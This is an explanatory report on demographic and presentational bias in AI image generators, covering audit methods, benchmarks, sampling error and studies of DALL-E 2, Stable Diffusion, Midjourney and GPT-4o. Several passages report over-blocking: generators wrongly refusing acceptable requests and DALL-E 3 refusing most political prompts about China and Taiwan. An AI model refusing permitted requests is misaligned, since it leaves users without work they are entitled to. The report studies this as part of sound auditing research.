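# Bias in AI-generated images of war, people and gender

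## How image generators picture people, the kinds of bias, and how audits measure them

A text-to-image system, or image generator, is software that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. The picture may resemble a photograph, a painting or a diagram. Well-known systems include OpenAI's DALL-E series and the image tool in its chatbot ChatGPT, Google's Imagen and Gemini, Midjourney, and Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and run. News media, advertisers and teachers increasingly use such pictures to inform people. When used this way, a picture of a nurse or a soldier also implies something about what nurses and soldiers look like.

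No prompt describes a person completely, so an image generator fills in the rest. A user who asks only for "a doctor" gets a doctor with a particular sex, age, skin tone, expression and setting. Researchers call a prompt neutral when it leaves open the trait they want to study. One picture is poor evidence of how a system fills such gaps, so researchers run audits in which they send a planned set of prompts, assign each resulting picture to categories, and count. The counts are often lopsided. When OpenAI tested its own systems on prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor", men made up 86 percent of the individuals drawn by DALL-E 3 and still made up 79 percent of those drawn by the newer generator inside GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025).

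Whether 79 percent is a bias, and how large a bias, depends on what the figure should have been, and people disagree about that.

### From prompt to picture

Image generators learn which shapes and colours go with which words from hundreds of millions or even billions of images, which developers collect from the web with the text that appeared beside them. Companies seldom make these collections public. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) names only broad sources (the public internet, outside partners, users and human trainers) and mentions filters against explicit and personal material. Such filters change which pictures of people the model learns from.

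Public collections are easier to inspect. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label almost 200 million people in a widely used set of 400 million image-caption pairs. It labelled about 42 percent male and 35 percent female; the rest were unclear or mixed. White people formed the largest ethnic group at roughly 28 percent, about four times the next largest, while more than half got no ethnic label. Among pictures whose captions contain crime words, the share of men was 57 percent above its usual level, the share of Black people was 51 percent above, and the share of people labelled Middle Eastern was about three times its usual level.

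Most image generators of recent years are diffusion models. In training, the developer's software takes a picture, spoils it with random noise, and adjusts the model until it can predict, with the caption as a guide, what noise went in. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, with the user's prompt in place of the caption. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, write the process in two lines:

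e = f(u; s)

x = g(e, ε)

Here u is the user's prompt and s is the provider's standing instructions, if any. The function f turns these into a list of numbers e, the text embedding, and g turns e and the random noise ε into the image x. Some newer systems differ in the second line. The GPT-4o generator is autoregressive, meaning it builds the image piece by piece and predicts each piece from the ones before it. In either design, the prompt determines some features of the image, and the others vary randomly but are heavily weighted toward what usually appeared with those words in the training pictures.

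Since the random noise ε changes from run to run, the same prompt produces a picture of a different person each time. Bias in this field is therefore a property of a batch of images, and a single picture of a male engineer is not biased on its own.

The gender mix of generated images follows the training data fairly closely. Girrbach and colleagues used two early versions of Stable Diffusion to generate up to 100 usable images for each of several thousand social categories, such as "sailor" or "client". They then compared the share of women in these images with the share in a collection of captioned web pictures for the same category. The two versions were trained on a larger, related collection, which the researchers expected to have a similar make-up. A straight line accounted for about 64 percent of the variation between categories. This means that categories with few women in the data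 tend to have few women in the output, but the two shares need not be equal. A generator that halved the share of women in every category would still fit a straight line perfectly.

Captions add a subtler skew because people mention gender when it surprises them. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) found that in Stable Diffusion's training data, 68 percent of female mechanics had a gender word in their captions, but only 30 percent of male mechanics did. Women made up 25 percent of the training pictures captioned with the word "engineer", but only 10 percent of those whose captions had no gender word. A user who types just "engineer" also leaves out gender, and Stable Diffusion drew women about 10 percent of the time.

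Many commercial services use a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to rewrite the prompt before the image model receives it. Users typically cannot switch this off, and the ordinary web page does not show them the new text. For *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026), Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues collected rewritten prompts from DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 through the interfaces that programmers use. Imagen changed "a couple" to a man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset. DALL-E 3 changed "a family" to a picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father, and three children who were Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern. Other rewritten prompts added a street of snow-dusted buildings for a lawyer in Finland and a koala for an Australian opposition politician.

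Urman and colleagues tested whether rewriting prompts changes the final images. They ran original and rewritten prompts about the United States, Britain, Australia and India through two image models that have no rewriting step of their own, so only the wording differed. The rewritten prompts added kangaroos and outback to the images of Australia, cobblestones and pubs to those of Britain, and marigolds and the Taj Mahal to those of India. India was a partial exception because the image models also produced bindis and dhotis from the original prompts. The design isolates the effect of rewriting well, but the study is narrow. It covers four English-speaking settings (a smaller follow-up on Switzerland pointed the same way) and one small rewriting model, which the researchers chose for its cost. It also relies on software to describe the pictures.

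Sometimes the rewriting produces no new text, because a language model processes the prompt under the provider's standing instructions and passes the result to the image model as numbers, called an embedding. Park and colleagues compared four such systems with four that use simpler text encoders, and found the language-model group more skewed on average across gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. The two groups differ in many other ways, so the comparison alone is weak evidence about the cause. Stronger evidence came from deleting the standing instructions, which weakened the gender associations in the embedding. Traits in text decoded from the embedding matched those in the finished images 64 percent of the time, a figure not corrected for matches expected by chance.

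A provider can also use the same step to reduce bias. *Ethical-Lens* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2024) added a layer to Stable Diffusion XL that rewrites prompts and checks or edits the results. The gender imbalance score, where lower is better, fell from 0.84 to 0.20, but the age score fell only from 0.94 to 0.57. Google paused Gemini's images of people in 2024 because a correction for diversity misfired. Generators are also doing more with the text before they draw. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a "thinking" mode that first reasons over a basic prompt and searches the web if needed.

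Moderation takes place both before and after an image is generated. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, a language model first checks the request and may refuse it. A monitoring model then checks the text and any uploaded pictures, and checks the finished image before the user sees it. Moderation can also block some subjects more often than others, which an audit that counts only finished images would miss. When Urman and colleagues tested DALL-E 3 in January 2025, it refused 72 percent of political prompts about China, 66 percent of those about Taiwan and 50 percent of those about Russia, compared with less than 17 percent for English-speaking countries. Imagen 4 refused none.

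### Who appears, and how they look

Researchers distinguish two kinds of bias in pictures of people. *Characteristics of AI-generated Images* (Döring, Le and Shevtsova, 2026) uses the term representational bias when a group appears systematically too often or too rarely, as when a hundred pictures of "a doctor" include hardly any women. Presentational bias concerns how a group is portrayed. For example, a set of pictures may include as many women as men, but show the women as young, slim and smiling and the men as serious and of all ages. A provider could completely correct the number of women without changing how they are portrayed.

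These names are easily confused with an older and broader term, representational harm. Urman and colleagues list erasure, exoticism and stereotyping as its usual categories. Stereotyped pictures of women are a representational harm in this broad sense, but this report classes them as presentational bias. Döring and colleagues use the harm terms more narrowly, linking representational harm to the marginalisation of groups that seldom appear and reserving "presentational harm" for the discrimination that stereotyped portrayals can reinforce. A count can establish bias, but showing that the bias harms anyone requires evidence about viewers.

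Some patterns in generated images do not obviously harm anyone. Generators often draw a computer programmer as a man with glasses. In *TIBET*, Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues (2023) class the tendency to show men as a societal bias and the glasses as an incidental correlation, meaning that glasses tended to appear with programmers in the data. They measure both because both narrow the range of pictures. The distinction is not always clear. Snow in one picture of Finland is harmless, but it is less harmless when every picture of Finland has it.

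### A codebook in four parts

Coding means assigning each image to defined categories, and a codebook contains the rules for doing so. The codebook by Döring and colleagues has four parts, which they illustrate with a study of 600 images about menstruation from 15 generators. Two trained coders independently coded 60 of the images to test whether different people applying the rules get the same results. In the table, AC1 measures their agreement, with 1 being perfect.

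| Part | Applies to | What the coder records | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-blocking | Legitimate prompts that researchers sent themselves | Image (0) or refusal message (1) | 1.00 |
| Flaws | All images; text errors only where the image contains text | At least one visual error; at least one text error | 0.86; 0.96 |
| Representational bias | Images with at least one person | Apparent gender; age group; skin tone; body type | 0.88; 0.88; 0.87; 0.90 |
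| Presentational bias | Images with at least one woman | Sexualised appearance; smiling; long hair; dress or skirt | 0.93; 0.86; 0.96; 1.00 |

Over-blocking is the refusal of a legitimate request, such as one for a picture for a campaign against child marriage that a filter mistakes for abuse. Auditors can easily identify refusals, but deciding which requests were legitimate is harder, and the rate depends heavily on the prompts they send. OpenAI found that GPT-4o's full set of safeguards wrongly refused about 14 percent of acceptable requests in material from outside testers who were trying to break the rules, and under 1 percent in prompts that resembled everyday use. OpenAI judged acceptability by its own policies, and a journalist or a sex educator might draw the line elsewhere and get a higher figure.

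Flaws are errors such as distorted limbs, impossible objects, and misspelled labels in a diagram. For gender, coders choose between female-appearing, male-appearing, and non-binary or gender-diverse-appearing, and they can mark any trait as "not codable". A refusal or a sixth finger is a fault in a single output. A "male-appearing" code is not a fault, so auditors can identify bias only by adding up the codes and comparing the total with a benchmark.

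To measure presentation, the published codebook records smiles, hair and dress, but only for women. If 80 percent of the women smile, that is a gender stereotype only if fewer of the men smile, or if fewer women smile in real photographs, so an auditor has to code the men as well. Döring and colleagues expect users to add variables, for example for ethnic, age and disability stereotypes. They also expect users to code surroundings, and cite generated science classrooms that look like the laboratories of elite schools.

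Pictures of war are hard to fit into this scheme. A sanitised image leaves out death, injury and suffering. Refusing a request for wounded civilians after an air strike is over-blocking, but often the generator returns a sanitised picture instead. OpenAI's rules for GPT-4o generally allowed violence in artistic and fictional settings but aimed to prevent photorealistic, graphic violence in certain contexts, and news illustrations tend to need photorealism. In a later test with prompts that OpenAI designed to produce violent or gory images, one version of ChatGPT Images 2.5 returned a picture within the rules for 83.1 percent of prompts, blocked 16.3 percent, and produced a forbidden picture for 0.64 percent. A tamer picture was thus about five times as common as a block. For the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI says it trained the model to turn such requests into safe ones.

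A coder would enter 0 for over-blocking in all those cases, and would find no flaws if details such as the number of fingers were correct. Presentational bias is the nearest category, provided the auditor extends it to people's physical condition and surroundings and compares the pictures with war photography. It still fits loosely, because if soldiers and civilians of every nation appear equally unhurt, the pictures misrepresent war without treating any group worse than another. Döring and colleagues treat framing, which concerns whether images present a topic as good, bad or taboo, as a separate kind of analysis. Sanitised war images arguably belong there as much as under bias.

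Historical errors pose a different problem for audits. Döring and colleagues mention requests for German soldiers of the Second World War that returned Black and Asian women in German uniform, a side effect of measures against bias. Such an image is flawed because it is factually wrong, but a coder looking for distorted limbs might pass it, and an auditor who took equal shares as the standard would score it as progress on representation. OpenAI tests for this separately, using prompts like "the founding fathers" where the correct answer has no demographic variety. DALL-E 3 matched the expected traits 92 percent of the time and GPT-4o 97 percent.

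### Running an audit

An audit starts with a choice of prompts, which can change the result considerably. Seshadri and colleagues tried four wordings for each of 62 occupations and measured how much more skewed the generated pictures were than the training pictures. The average excess was about 10 percentage points with "A photo of the face of" and nearly 18 with "A portrait photo of". Hand-picked prompts can also miss bias entirely. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) describes software that searches for natural-sounding prompts that produce skewed results. Models that had been corrected for bias and looked balanced on hand-picked prompts still produced up to 76 percent men on prompts the software found.

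Averages over prompts can also hide bias, as Chinchure and colleagues point out. A system that drew only male engineers and only female nurses would average 50 percent men across those two prompts. They instead compare each prompt with altered versions of itself. For example, they generate 48 images each for "a computer programmer", a male one and a female one, then check which altered set the neutral set resembles more. OpenAI runs each prompt 20 times and checks whether more than one gender appears. When GPT-4o was given prompts for a single person, this happened for only 46 percent of them. For the rest, all 20 images showed the same gender, which suggests a stronger bias than the overall figure of 79 percent men.

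The study by Urman and colleagues used one image per prompt, the one by Park and colleagues used ten, and the one by Seshadri and colleagues used 500. The typical sampling error of a share p in n images is √(p(1−p)/n). If a system's true share of women is 30 percent, the share in ten images will typically be off by about 14 points, in 100 images by about 5 and in 500 by about 2. A small batch matters little when a study averages over a thousand prompts, but it cannot support a claim about any one of them. Even 500 pictures of "a nurse" give a precise estimate only for that prompt, not for "a nurse at work".

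Audits should also record the system's version and the date. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a system card for ChatGPT Images 2.6, and DALL-E 3's percentages may not apply to it.

People or software then code the images. Software can handle far more images but has drawbacks. Seshadri and colleagues kept only pictures with a single detectable face to which the program CLIP assigned a gender with at least 90 percent confidence. This excludes ambiguous faces, which may not be a random sample. Stable Diffusion also uses part of CLIP to process its prompts, so the image generator shares a component with the program used to classify its images. Park and colleagues checked their software's coding against that of two other programs and found high agreement. This is some evidence of accuracy, but programs trained on similar web pictures may well make the same mistakes.

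Measures of agreement between human coders need to correct for chance, because two people who both tick "smiling" nearly every time will often match even if they never look at the images. The usual formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), but different scores estimate chance agreement differently, and the results can be far apart. Suppose two coders judge 60 women: both see a smile in 54, both see none in 2, and they split on 4, two each way. They agree on 93 percent. Cohen's kappa, the most common score, is 0.46, while Gwet's AC1, which Döring and colleagues used, is 0.92. AC1 gives more sensible results when one answer dominates, which is the reason to use it, but an AC1 of 0.87 in one study and a kappa of 0.65 in another do not show that the first team had better coders.

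### A face that belongs to nobody

A generated face, unlike a photograph, does not show a real person who could in principle state their own gender or ethnicity. A coder can therefore record only how the face looks to them, and the label cannot be right or wrong. That is why careful codebooks use "female-appearing" instead of "female".

People can disagree even about which ethnicity someone in a picture appears to be. Girrbach and colleagues asked two people to label 648 pictures from the web, and their agreement on race and ethnicity had a kappa of 0.654. They often disagreed over who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and over East Asian and Southeast Asian faces. The researchers' software agreed with the humans almost as well (0.638) as the humans agreed with each other. This supports using the software, but the labels are still a shaky basis for precise percentages. For example, a finding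 that a generator draws 5 percent Latino and 5 percent Middle Eastern people depends on the distinction that coders find hardest.

Gender caused fewer problems, and the software and the human coders never confused male with female. But when the body was mostly hidden, the software sometimes inferred gender from clothing. This matters for audits of presentation, because if a figure is labelled a woman on the basis of a dress, the finding that women wear dresses is circular. Most automatic labelling also uses only two genders. Seshadri and colleagues excluded non-binary people because guessing that identity from appearance risks misrepresenting them, so their data cannot show whether the system ever depicts non-binary people.

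Classifying people in images by their appearance suits an audit of what viewers will see, because viewers go by appearance too. It makes comparisons with official statistics less exact, because those statistics generally rest on what people report about themselves. The mismatch is presumably small for men and women in an occupation, but it could be considerable for ethnicity, since people who give the same answer on a form can look very different.

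### What to compare the count with

A benchmark is the distribution against which an auditor judges the images. Common benchmarks are equal shares, workforce or population statistics, and existing pictures, such as photographs in general or the system's own training data. Park and colleagues use equal shares, with a bias score that is 0 when every group appears equally often and 1 at the opposite extreme. OpenAI writes that its figures imply no single "correct" balance of gender or race. But the company says it wants to raise its preferred measure, entropy, which is highest at equal shares, so it favors more equal shares even if it doesn't aim for exactly equal ones.

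Döring and colleagues note that varied pictures of surgeons reflect the diversity of surgeons worldwide and may encourage more kinds of people to enter the profession. But the same pictures may also conceal how far white, non-disabled men still dominate academic posts in many Western countries. Researchers could test which mix viewers prefer, but that would not settle which mix is accurate.

Existing pictures answer a narrower question, whether the generator adds to a skew that was already there. The name for such an addition is amplification. Seshadri and colleagues compute it for each occupation as

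A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. For engineers that is |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 15 points. Across occupations the average was 12.57 points. But T depends on which training pictures one selects. When the researchers left out captions with gender words, the average fell to 8.66, and when they also chose captions that resembled the prompts, it fell to 4.35. About two-thirds of the apparent amplification had come from comparing unlike texts. This is a real finding about the model, and it exonerates the model to a degree. It changes nothing for the user, who types "engineer" and gets men nine times out of ten.

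A hypothetical example shows how much the benchmark matters. A researcher gives a generator the same neutral prompt for an occupation 100 times, and 12 of the images show a woman. Women make up 30 percent of the occupation's workforce and 15 percent of the people in existing photographs of it. The last column of the table gives the probability that a system whose true share of women equalled the benchmark would produce 12 or fewer images of women in 100 by chance.

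| Benchmark | Women expected | Shortfall | Found as a share of expected | Chance of 12 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 38 points | 24% | Practically nil |
| Workforce | 30 | 18 points | 40% | About 1 in 50,000 |
| Existing photographs | 15 | 3 points | 80% | About 1 in 4 |

The bias is very large relative to equal shares and large relative to the workforce, but it may not exist relative to the photographs. Finding 12 women in 100 pictures is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 7 to 20 percent. That range includes the photographs' 15 percent, so the researcher has no evidence of amplification but cannot rule it out. With 120 women in 1,000 pictures, the range would shrink to roughly 10 to 14 percent, and the same 3-point gap would be hard to attribute to chance. The test also treats the 15 percent as exact, but that figure has its own sampling error if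 it comes from a hand count of a few hundred photographs.

Audits that make many comparisons can also find differences that are due to chance. In its evaluation of ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI made 60 comparisons with the previous version and flagged differences that would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time. It stated that it had not adjusted for the number of comparisons, so as many as three would likely be flagged even if nothing had changed. An audit of 60 occupations has the same problem.

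In the invented case, 15 of the 18 points between the workforce and the generated pictures were already there in the photographs, so the generator added at most 3. Those 3 points are relevant to whether the software is at fault, while the full 18 are relevant to what schoolchildren learn about the occupation. The choice of benchmark can even change the direction of the bias. If 20 of the 100 pictures had shown women, the generator would have underrepresented them by 10 points against the workforce and overrepresented them by 5 against the photographs.

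## Women and men at work in DALL-E 2 images

An audit of DALL-E 2, the image generator OpenAI released in 2022, introduced this field to the distinction between who appears in generated images and how they look. In *Smiling Women Pitching Down* (2023; journal publication 2024), Sun and colleagues examined 15,300 DALL-E 2 images of 153 occupations, an average of 100 images each. They compared these with 2021 US census labour statistics and with Google Images results.

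DALL-E 2 drew too few women in occupations where most workers are men, and too many where most workers are women. It also tended to show more women than men smiling and with their heads tipped downward, particularly in female-dominated occupations. Both biases were stronger than in Google Images.

OpenAI already knew that DALL-E 2 had such problems. Its "Risks and Limitations" document used pictures of lawyers and flight attendants as examples of gender and racial bias, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about AI failures. The audits of 2023 tried to measure how many occupations have the problem and how large it is, which a few examples cannot show.

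### Exaggeration and the male default

DALL-E 2 exaggerated the gender make-up of occupations, showing too few women in jobs held mostly by men and too many in jobs held mostly by women. A generator that drew women 40 percent of the time regardless of occupation would make the opposite errors, showing too many female mechanics and too few female nurses.

That error is easy to confuse with another. T is the percentage of women among an occupation's workers, and G is the percentage of women in the generated images.

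Exaggeration: G = 50 + k(T − 50), with k greater than 1

Male default: G = cT, with c between 0 and 1

In an occupation with 20 percent women, exaggeration that multiplies the distance from 50 percent by k = 1.3 lowers the share of women in the images to 11 percent. A male default that multiplies the share of women by c = 0.5 lowers it to 10 percent, which is almost the same. In an occupation with 80 percent women, exaggeration raises the share to 89 percent, while the male default lowers it to 40 percent. An audit therefore needs female-dominated occupations to tell the two errors apart. Providers need to know which error their system makes, because adding women to every occupation would reduce a male default but make exaggeration worse among nurses.

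The amplification formula of Seshadri and colleagues, |G − 50| − |T − 50|, can be misleading here. For the occupation that drops from 80 to 40 percent women, the share of women halves, but the formula gives −20. This looks like an improvement because 40 is closer to an even split than 80.

The DALL-E 2 result is consistent with exaggerating real gender imbalances, while Stable Diffusion seems more inclined to draw men by default. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared four versions of Stable Diffusion with American labour statistics for 20 occupations. In version 1.5, the share of women was on average 27 percentage points below the real share, and 41 points below it in occupations classed as female. Women make up 92 percent of American hair stylists but 31 percent of those in one version's images, and 74 percent of teachers but 17 percent of those in another's.

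For Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023), reporters used Stable Diffusion to make 300 images for each of 14 jobs, seven high-paying and seven low-paying, plus 900 for three prompts about crime. They labelled perceived gender in all 5,100 images by hand. Men outnumbered women almost three to one. Women made up about 3 percent of the generated judges, compared with 34 percent of real American judges. Housekeepers and cashiers were exceptions to the male majority, and Bloomberg concluded that women were overrepresented in low-paying work. However, Bloomberg picked the jobs by pay, and many low-paying jobs are also female-dominated, so 14 jobs are too few to show whether the gender balance in the images was related to pay or to the share of women who do each job.

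The findings on DALL-E 2 itself are harder to reconcile. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) gave three systems the prompt "Photo portrait of a" followed by each of 146 occupations. One program then wrote a caption for every image, and another answered the question "What word best describes this person's appearance?" The researchers counted gender words such as "woman" and "man". Each figure in the table is the share of women among the descriptions that contained such a word. The share of women in the labour statistics is 47 percent.

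| System | Women, by captions | Women, by short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 38% | 38% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 33% | 31% |
| DALL-E 2 | 20% | 22% |

An overall share of 20 percent women in DALL-E 2's images is hard to reconcile with an excess of women in female-dominated jobs. Suppose a third of the occupations are female-dominated and women average 75 percent of the workers in them. A generator that matched those shares would draw 25 percent women across all occupations, more than DALL-E 2 does, even if it drew no women in any other job.

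Both results could be right, because they came from different lists of occupations and different prompts. OpenAI had also introduced a hidden technique in 2022 to make DALL-E 2's people more diverse, and any later change to it would have altered the counts. The captioning program might write "a man" whenever a figure is ambiguous. The second program's results are some evidence against this, because it used a gender word in fewer than half of its answers and still gave almost the same share.

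García-Ull and Melero-Lázaro (2023) found strong stereotypes of both sexes in DALL-E 2's pictures. They collected 666 images of professionals, nine per query, and scored each by eye from 1 (not stereotypical) to 3 (strongly stereotypical). They classed 21.6 percent as full stereotypes of women and 37.8 percent as full stereotypes of men. Their three-point scale is crude and doesn't measure whether the images exaggerate gender imbalances in the real workforce. The evidence that DALL-E 2 drew too few women in male-dominated jobs is good, but the claim that it drew too many in female-dominated jobs therefore depends much more on a single study, by Sun and colleagues.

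### Worse than an image search

Comparing DALL-E 2 with Google Images is of practical use because someone who wanted a picture of a plumber in 2022 could either generate one or search for one. The comparison is also a stricter test than it sounds, because the search results were themselves skewed. Pew Research Center (2018) used software to label people as male or female in over 10,000 images, drawn from the top 100 Google results for each of 105 common occupations. Men made up 60 percent of the people shown. In most of the jobs, women made up a smaller share of the people in the images than of the actual workers, and they also appeared lower down the results.

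Sun and colleagues found that DALL-E 2 was more biased than that, and a second study supports their finding. *Bias in Generative AI* (Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues, 2024) examined occupational images from DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and found that all three were more biased against women than either labour statistics or Google's images.

It is unclear whether DALL-E 2 added to the bias in its training images, because OpenAI did not publish them. Google Images is only a proxy for them, and its ranking system determines which pictures users see first. Stable Diffusion's apparent amplification of bias shrank when Seshadri and colleagues compared its images with more closely matched training images, and the gap between DALL-E 2 and Google Images might also shrink in a better-matched comparison.

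OpenAI's filters may be part of the cause. According to Luccioni and colleagues, DALL-E 2's developers found that removing explicit pictures from the training data made bias worse, and they had to add corrections afterwards. The filter probably removed more women than men, which would lower the share of women in every occupation but could not explain why women were overrepresented in female-dominated ones.

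### What a smile and a lowered head mean

Pitch is the angle of a head's tilt up or down. Programs that analyse faces usually report it together with yaw, a turn to the left or right, and roll, a sideways tilt toward the shoulder. They work out these angles from the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth. Pitch suits a large audit because it is a number that a program can estimate for thousands of faces. Human coders would struggle to judge a difference of a few degrees by eye.

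Sun and colleagues read smiling and a lowered head as signs of lower status, reasoning that people in a weaker position smile to please or placate others and lower their heads in deference, as in a bow. If a generator gives these signs mostly to women, a picture of a female manager shows her with the manner of a subordinate, and counting female managers would not reveal this.

Reading women's smiles as a sign of low status is plausible but incomplete. *The Digital Mirror* (2025), a later study of work images from DALL-E 3 and another generator, Ideogram, describes smiling women as looking "friendly, cooperative, and submissive", but a chief executive can smile in an annual report without being submissive. In laboratory recordings, women smiled more often than men while watching friendly interactions, but less often than men while watching displays of dominance. Smiling therefore depends on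 the situation, and some of the gap between women and men in generated images could reflect how people behave. The bias is stronger in DALL-E 2 than in Google Images, which suggests that it was not all copied from ordinary photographs. But this difference supports a claim about exaggerated warmth better than one about low status.

Smiles need to be counted as a share of each sex. Of the 192 women and 410 men that *The Digital Mirror* covers, 72.9 percent of the women smile and 29.5 percent of the men. The counts are much closer, at about 140 women and 121 men, because the sample has more than twice as many men. In female-dominated occupations, a generator that draws mostly women will produce more smiling women than smiling men even if both sexes smile equally often.

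A lowered head is harder to interpret than a smile because estimated pitch is normally relative to the camera, so a high camera can produce the same number as a bowed head. A camera 15 centimetres above the eyes of someone 1.5 metres away adds about 6 degrees of downward pitch if the person looks straight ahead. A high camera angle may well make a person look less powerful, but this effect comes from the framing rather than the person's posture.

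People may also look down because their work requires it. Nurses look at patients, teachers at small children and seamstresses at cloth. If female-dominated occupations involve more looking down, that could explain why the bias is largest in them. Comparing women with men in the same occupation removes much of this problem, provided there are enough of both. A lowered head can also look threatening when the eyes are fixed on the viewer. The angle of the head alone doesn't distinguish this from modesty, so the direction of the gaze would be needed as well.

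In a fairly inexpensive experiment, researchers could show people the same generated face at several angles, with and without a smile, and ask how senior or powerful the person seems. Without such ratings, the head pitch in these images is good evidence that DALL-E 2 posed women and men differently, but weak evidence that it made the women look subordinate.

An auditor can learn the least about how DALL-E 2 portrayed women in the jobs from which it removed the most of them. If five of 100 images of an occupation show women, the share of those women who smile has a typical sampling error of up to 22 percentage points. Pooling many such jobs helps, but a few occupations with more women can then dominate the result.

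### Software labels and an American benchmark

Sun and colleagues used software to sort the faces in DALL-E 2 images into male and female. Bloomberg's reporters labelled gender by hand because such software often mistakes women of colour for men. If the software labelled one woman in ten as a man, a true share of 12 percent women would become 10.8 percent, and a true share of 85 percent would become 76.5 percent. This error would make the shortage of women in male-dominated jobs look slightly larger and their excess in female-dominated jobs look smaller, so it cannot have created that excess.

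Software that judged gender by a hard hat or an apron would be a bigger problem, since that alone would produce exaggeration. *Online images amplify gender bias*, which studied real pictures from Google Images, offers some reassurance, as its findings held whether or not software cropped the pictures to the faces before people or a classifier labelled them. Generated faces may be less clear-cut than photographs, so having human coders check a sample of the DALL-E 2 images would be more convincing. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023), another early audit of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, used both human and automated evaluation.

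Two labels also leave out people who appear neither male nor female, and Luccioni and colleagues preferred not to label generated people at all. For their main method, they made 2,040 reference images from 68 prompts that named a gender, an ethnicity or both, and used software to group these into 24 clusters by visual similarity. They then checked which clusters the images of each occupation resembled. This avoids forcing each face into a category, but it does not produce a percentage of women to compare with census figures. For that comparison, they had to count "woman" and "man" in captions generated by a program, so the percentage depends on which words the program used.

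DALL-E 2 had users around the world, but the census benchmark describes only the United States. Bloomberg defends an American benchmark for Stable Diffusion by arguing that much of the web's material comes from the United States and that most of the captions in the training data are in English. This benchmark is reasonable for testing whether a generator departs from the society its pictures came from, but a user in Finland or India has little reason to care about that comparison.

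The direction of the bias may not depend much on the country. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared images from newer generators with American and global labour data for 75 professions. In stereotypically male professions, the images showed more men than either benchmark, by 8.5 points against the global data. In stereotypically female professions, they showed fewer men, by 5.6 points against the American data and 2.9 against the global data. DALL-E 2 images had the same two-sided pattern. The standard deviation around the 2.9 points was nearly 18, so in many cases the images must have shown more men than the global data.

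Even within one country, the auditor has to match each prompt to an official category. *Newer Is Not Fairer* uses a benchmark of 46 percent women for "cleaner", but in American statistics women are 29 percent of janitors. In images from the four Stable Diffusion versions, between 8 and 20 percent of cleaners were women. The shortfall is at least 26 points against the first benchmark and between 9 and 21 against the second. An audit of 153 occupations involves many such choices, which probably have little effect on the average but a large effect on the result for any single job.

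All the systems in these 2023 audits have since been replaced, so the percentages describe older systems. Newer versions have not been steadily fairer. In Stable Diffusion, the average shortfall of women rose from 27 points in version 1.5 to 31 in SDXL, then fell to 20 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

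## "Competent" and "warm" people on three image generators

When audits ask for images of people at work, the results depend on which jobs the researchers pick and who really does those jobs. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, asked three image generators for portraits of a "person", a "warm person" and a "competent person", without naming any jobs, and counted the women and men. Women made up 73.4 percent of the portraits for "person", 71.4 percent for "warm person" and 23.4 percent for "competent person".

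The figure for "person" was the opposite of the researchers' hypothesis that men would outnumber women. They had preregistered the study, meaning they recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

### What the adjectives change

The adjectives "competent" and "warm" come from the stereotype content model, a theory in social psychology that Fiske and colleagues published in 2002. It holds that people judge others mainly on warmth (traits such as friendliness and trustworthiness) and competence (traits such as intelligence and confidence). The usual stereotype rates women higher than men on warmth and lower on competence. If a generator has learned this stereotype, adding "warm" to a prompt should raise the share of women in its images, and adding "competent" should lower it.

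Weinmann and colleagues used DALL-E 3 (through Microsoft's Bing), Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). They made 1,344 portraits in March and April 2025, in two rounds four weeks apart so that a brief change in one of the services would not determine the result. Every prompt began with "color portrait photograph of a". One researcher labelled gender by eye, and a second independently labelled a fifth of the images and agreed on all of them. The table gives the number of women among the 64 images for each prompt and generator.

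| Generator | "Person" | "Warm person" | "Competent person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 31 (48.4%) | 29 (45.3%) | 18 (28.1%) |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 54 (84.4%) | 56 (87.5%) | 27 (42.2%) |
| SDXL | 56 (87.5%) | 52 (81.3%) | 0 (0%) |
| All three | 141 of 192 (73.4%) | 137 of 192 (71.4%) | 45 of 192 (23.4%) |

"Warm" made almost no difference to the share of women. In Midjourney and SDXL the share had little room to rise, but in DALL-E 3 it had plenty of room and fell slightly. The researchers point out that the word is also ambiguous, because a "warm person" could be someone in a woolly hat. Prompts with "friendly" or "trustworthy" would better test whether generators associate warmth with women.

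"Competent" lowered the share of women in all three generators. In SDXL, it fell from 56 of 64 images to none. SDXL's true share could be above zero but is probably below 6 percent. The drop in DALL-E 3 is much less certain. With 64 images per prompt, it could be anywhere from about 4 to 37 percentage points.

Whether Midjourney's images of a "competent person" are stereotyped depends on the benchmark. Women made up 42 percent of them, which is not significantly different from an equal split, so the researchers report no overrepresentation of men. By that standard, "competent person" is Midjourney's fairest prompt. Adding "competent" to "person", though, halved the share of women. An equal split is a reasonable benchmark for who appears in the pictures, but the stereotype content model is used to predict what the adjective changes, and on that test Midjourney is strongly stereotyped.

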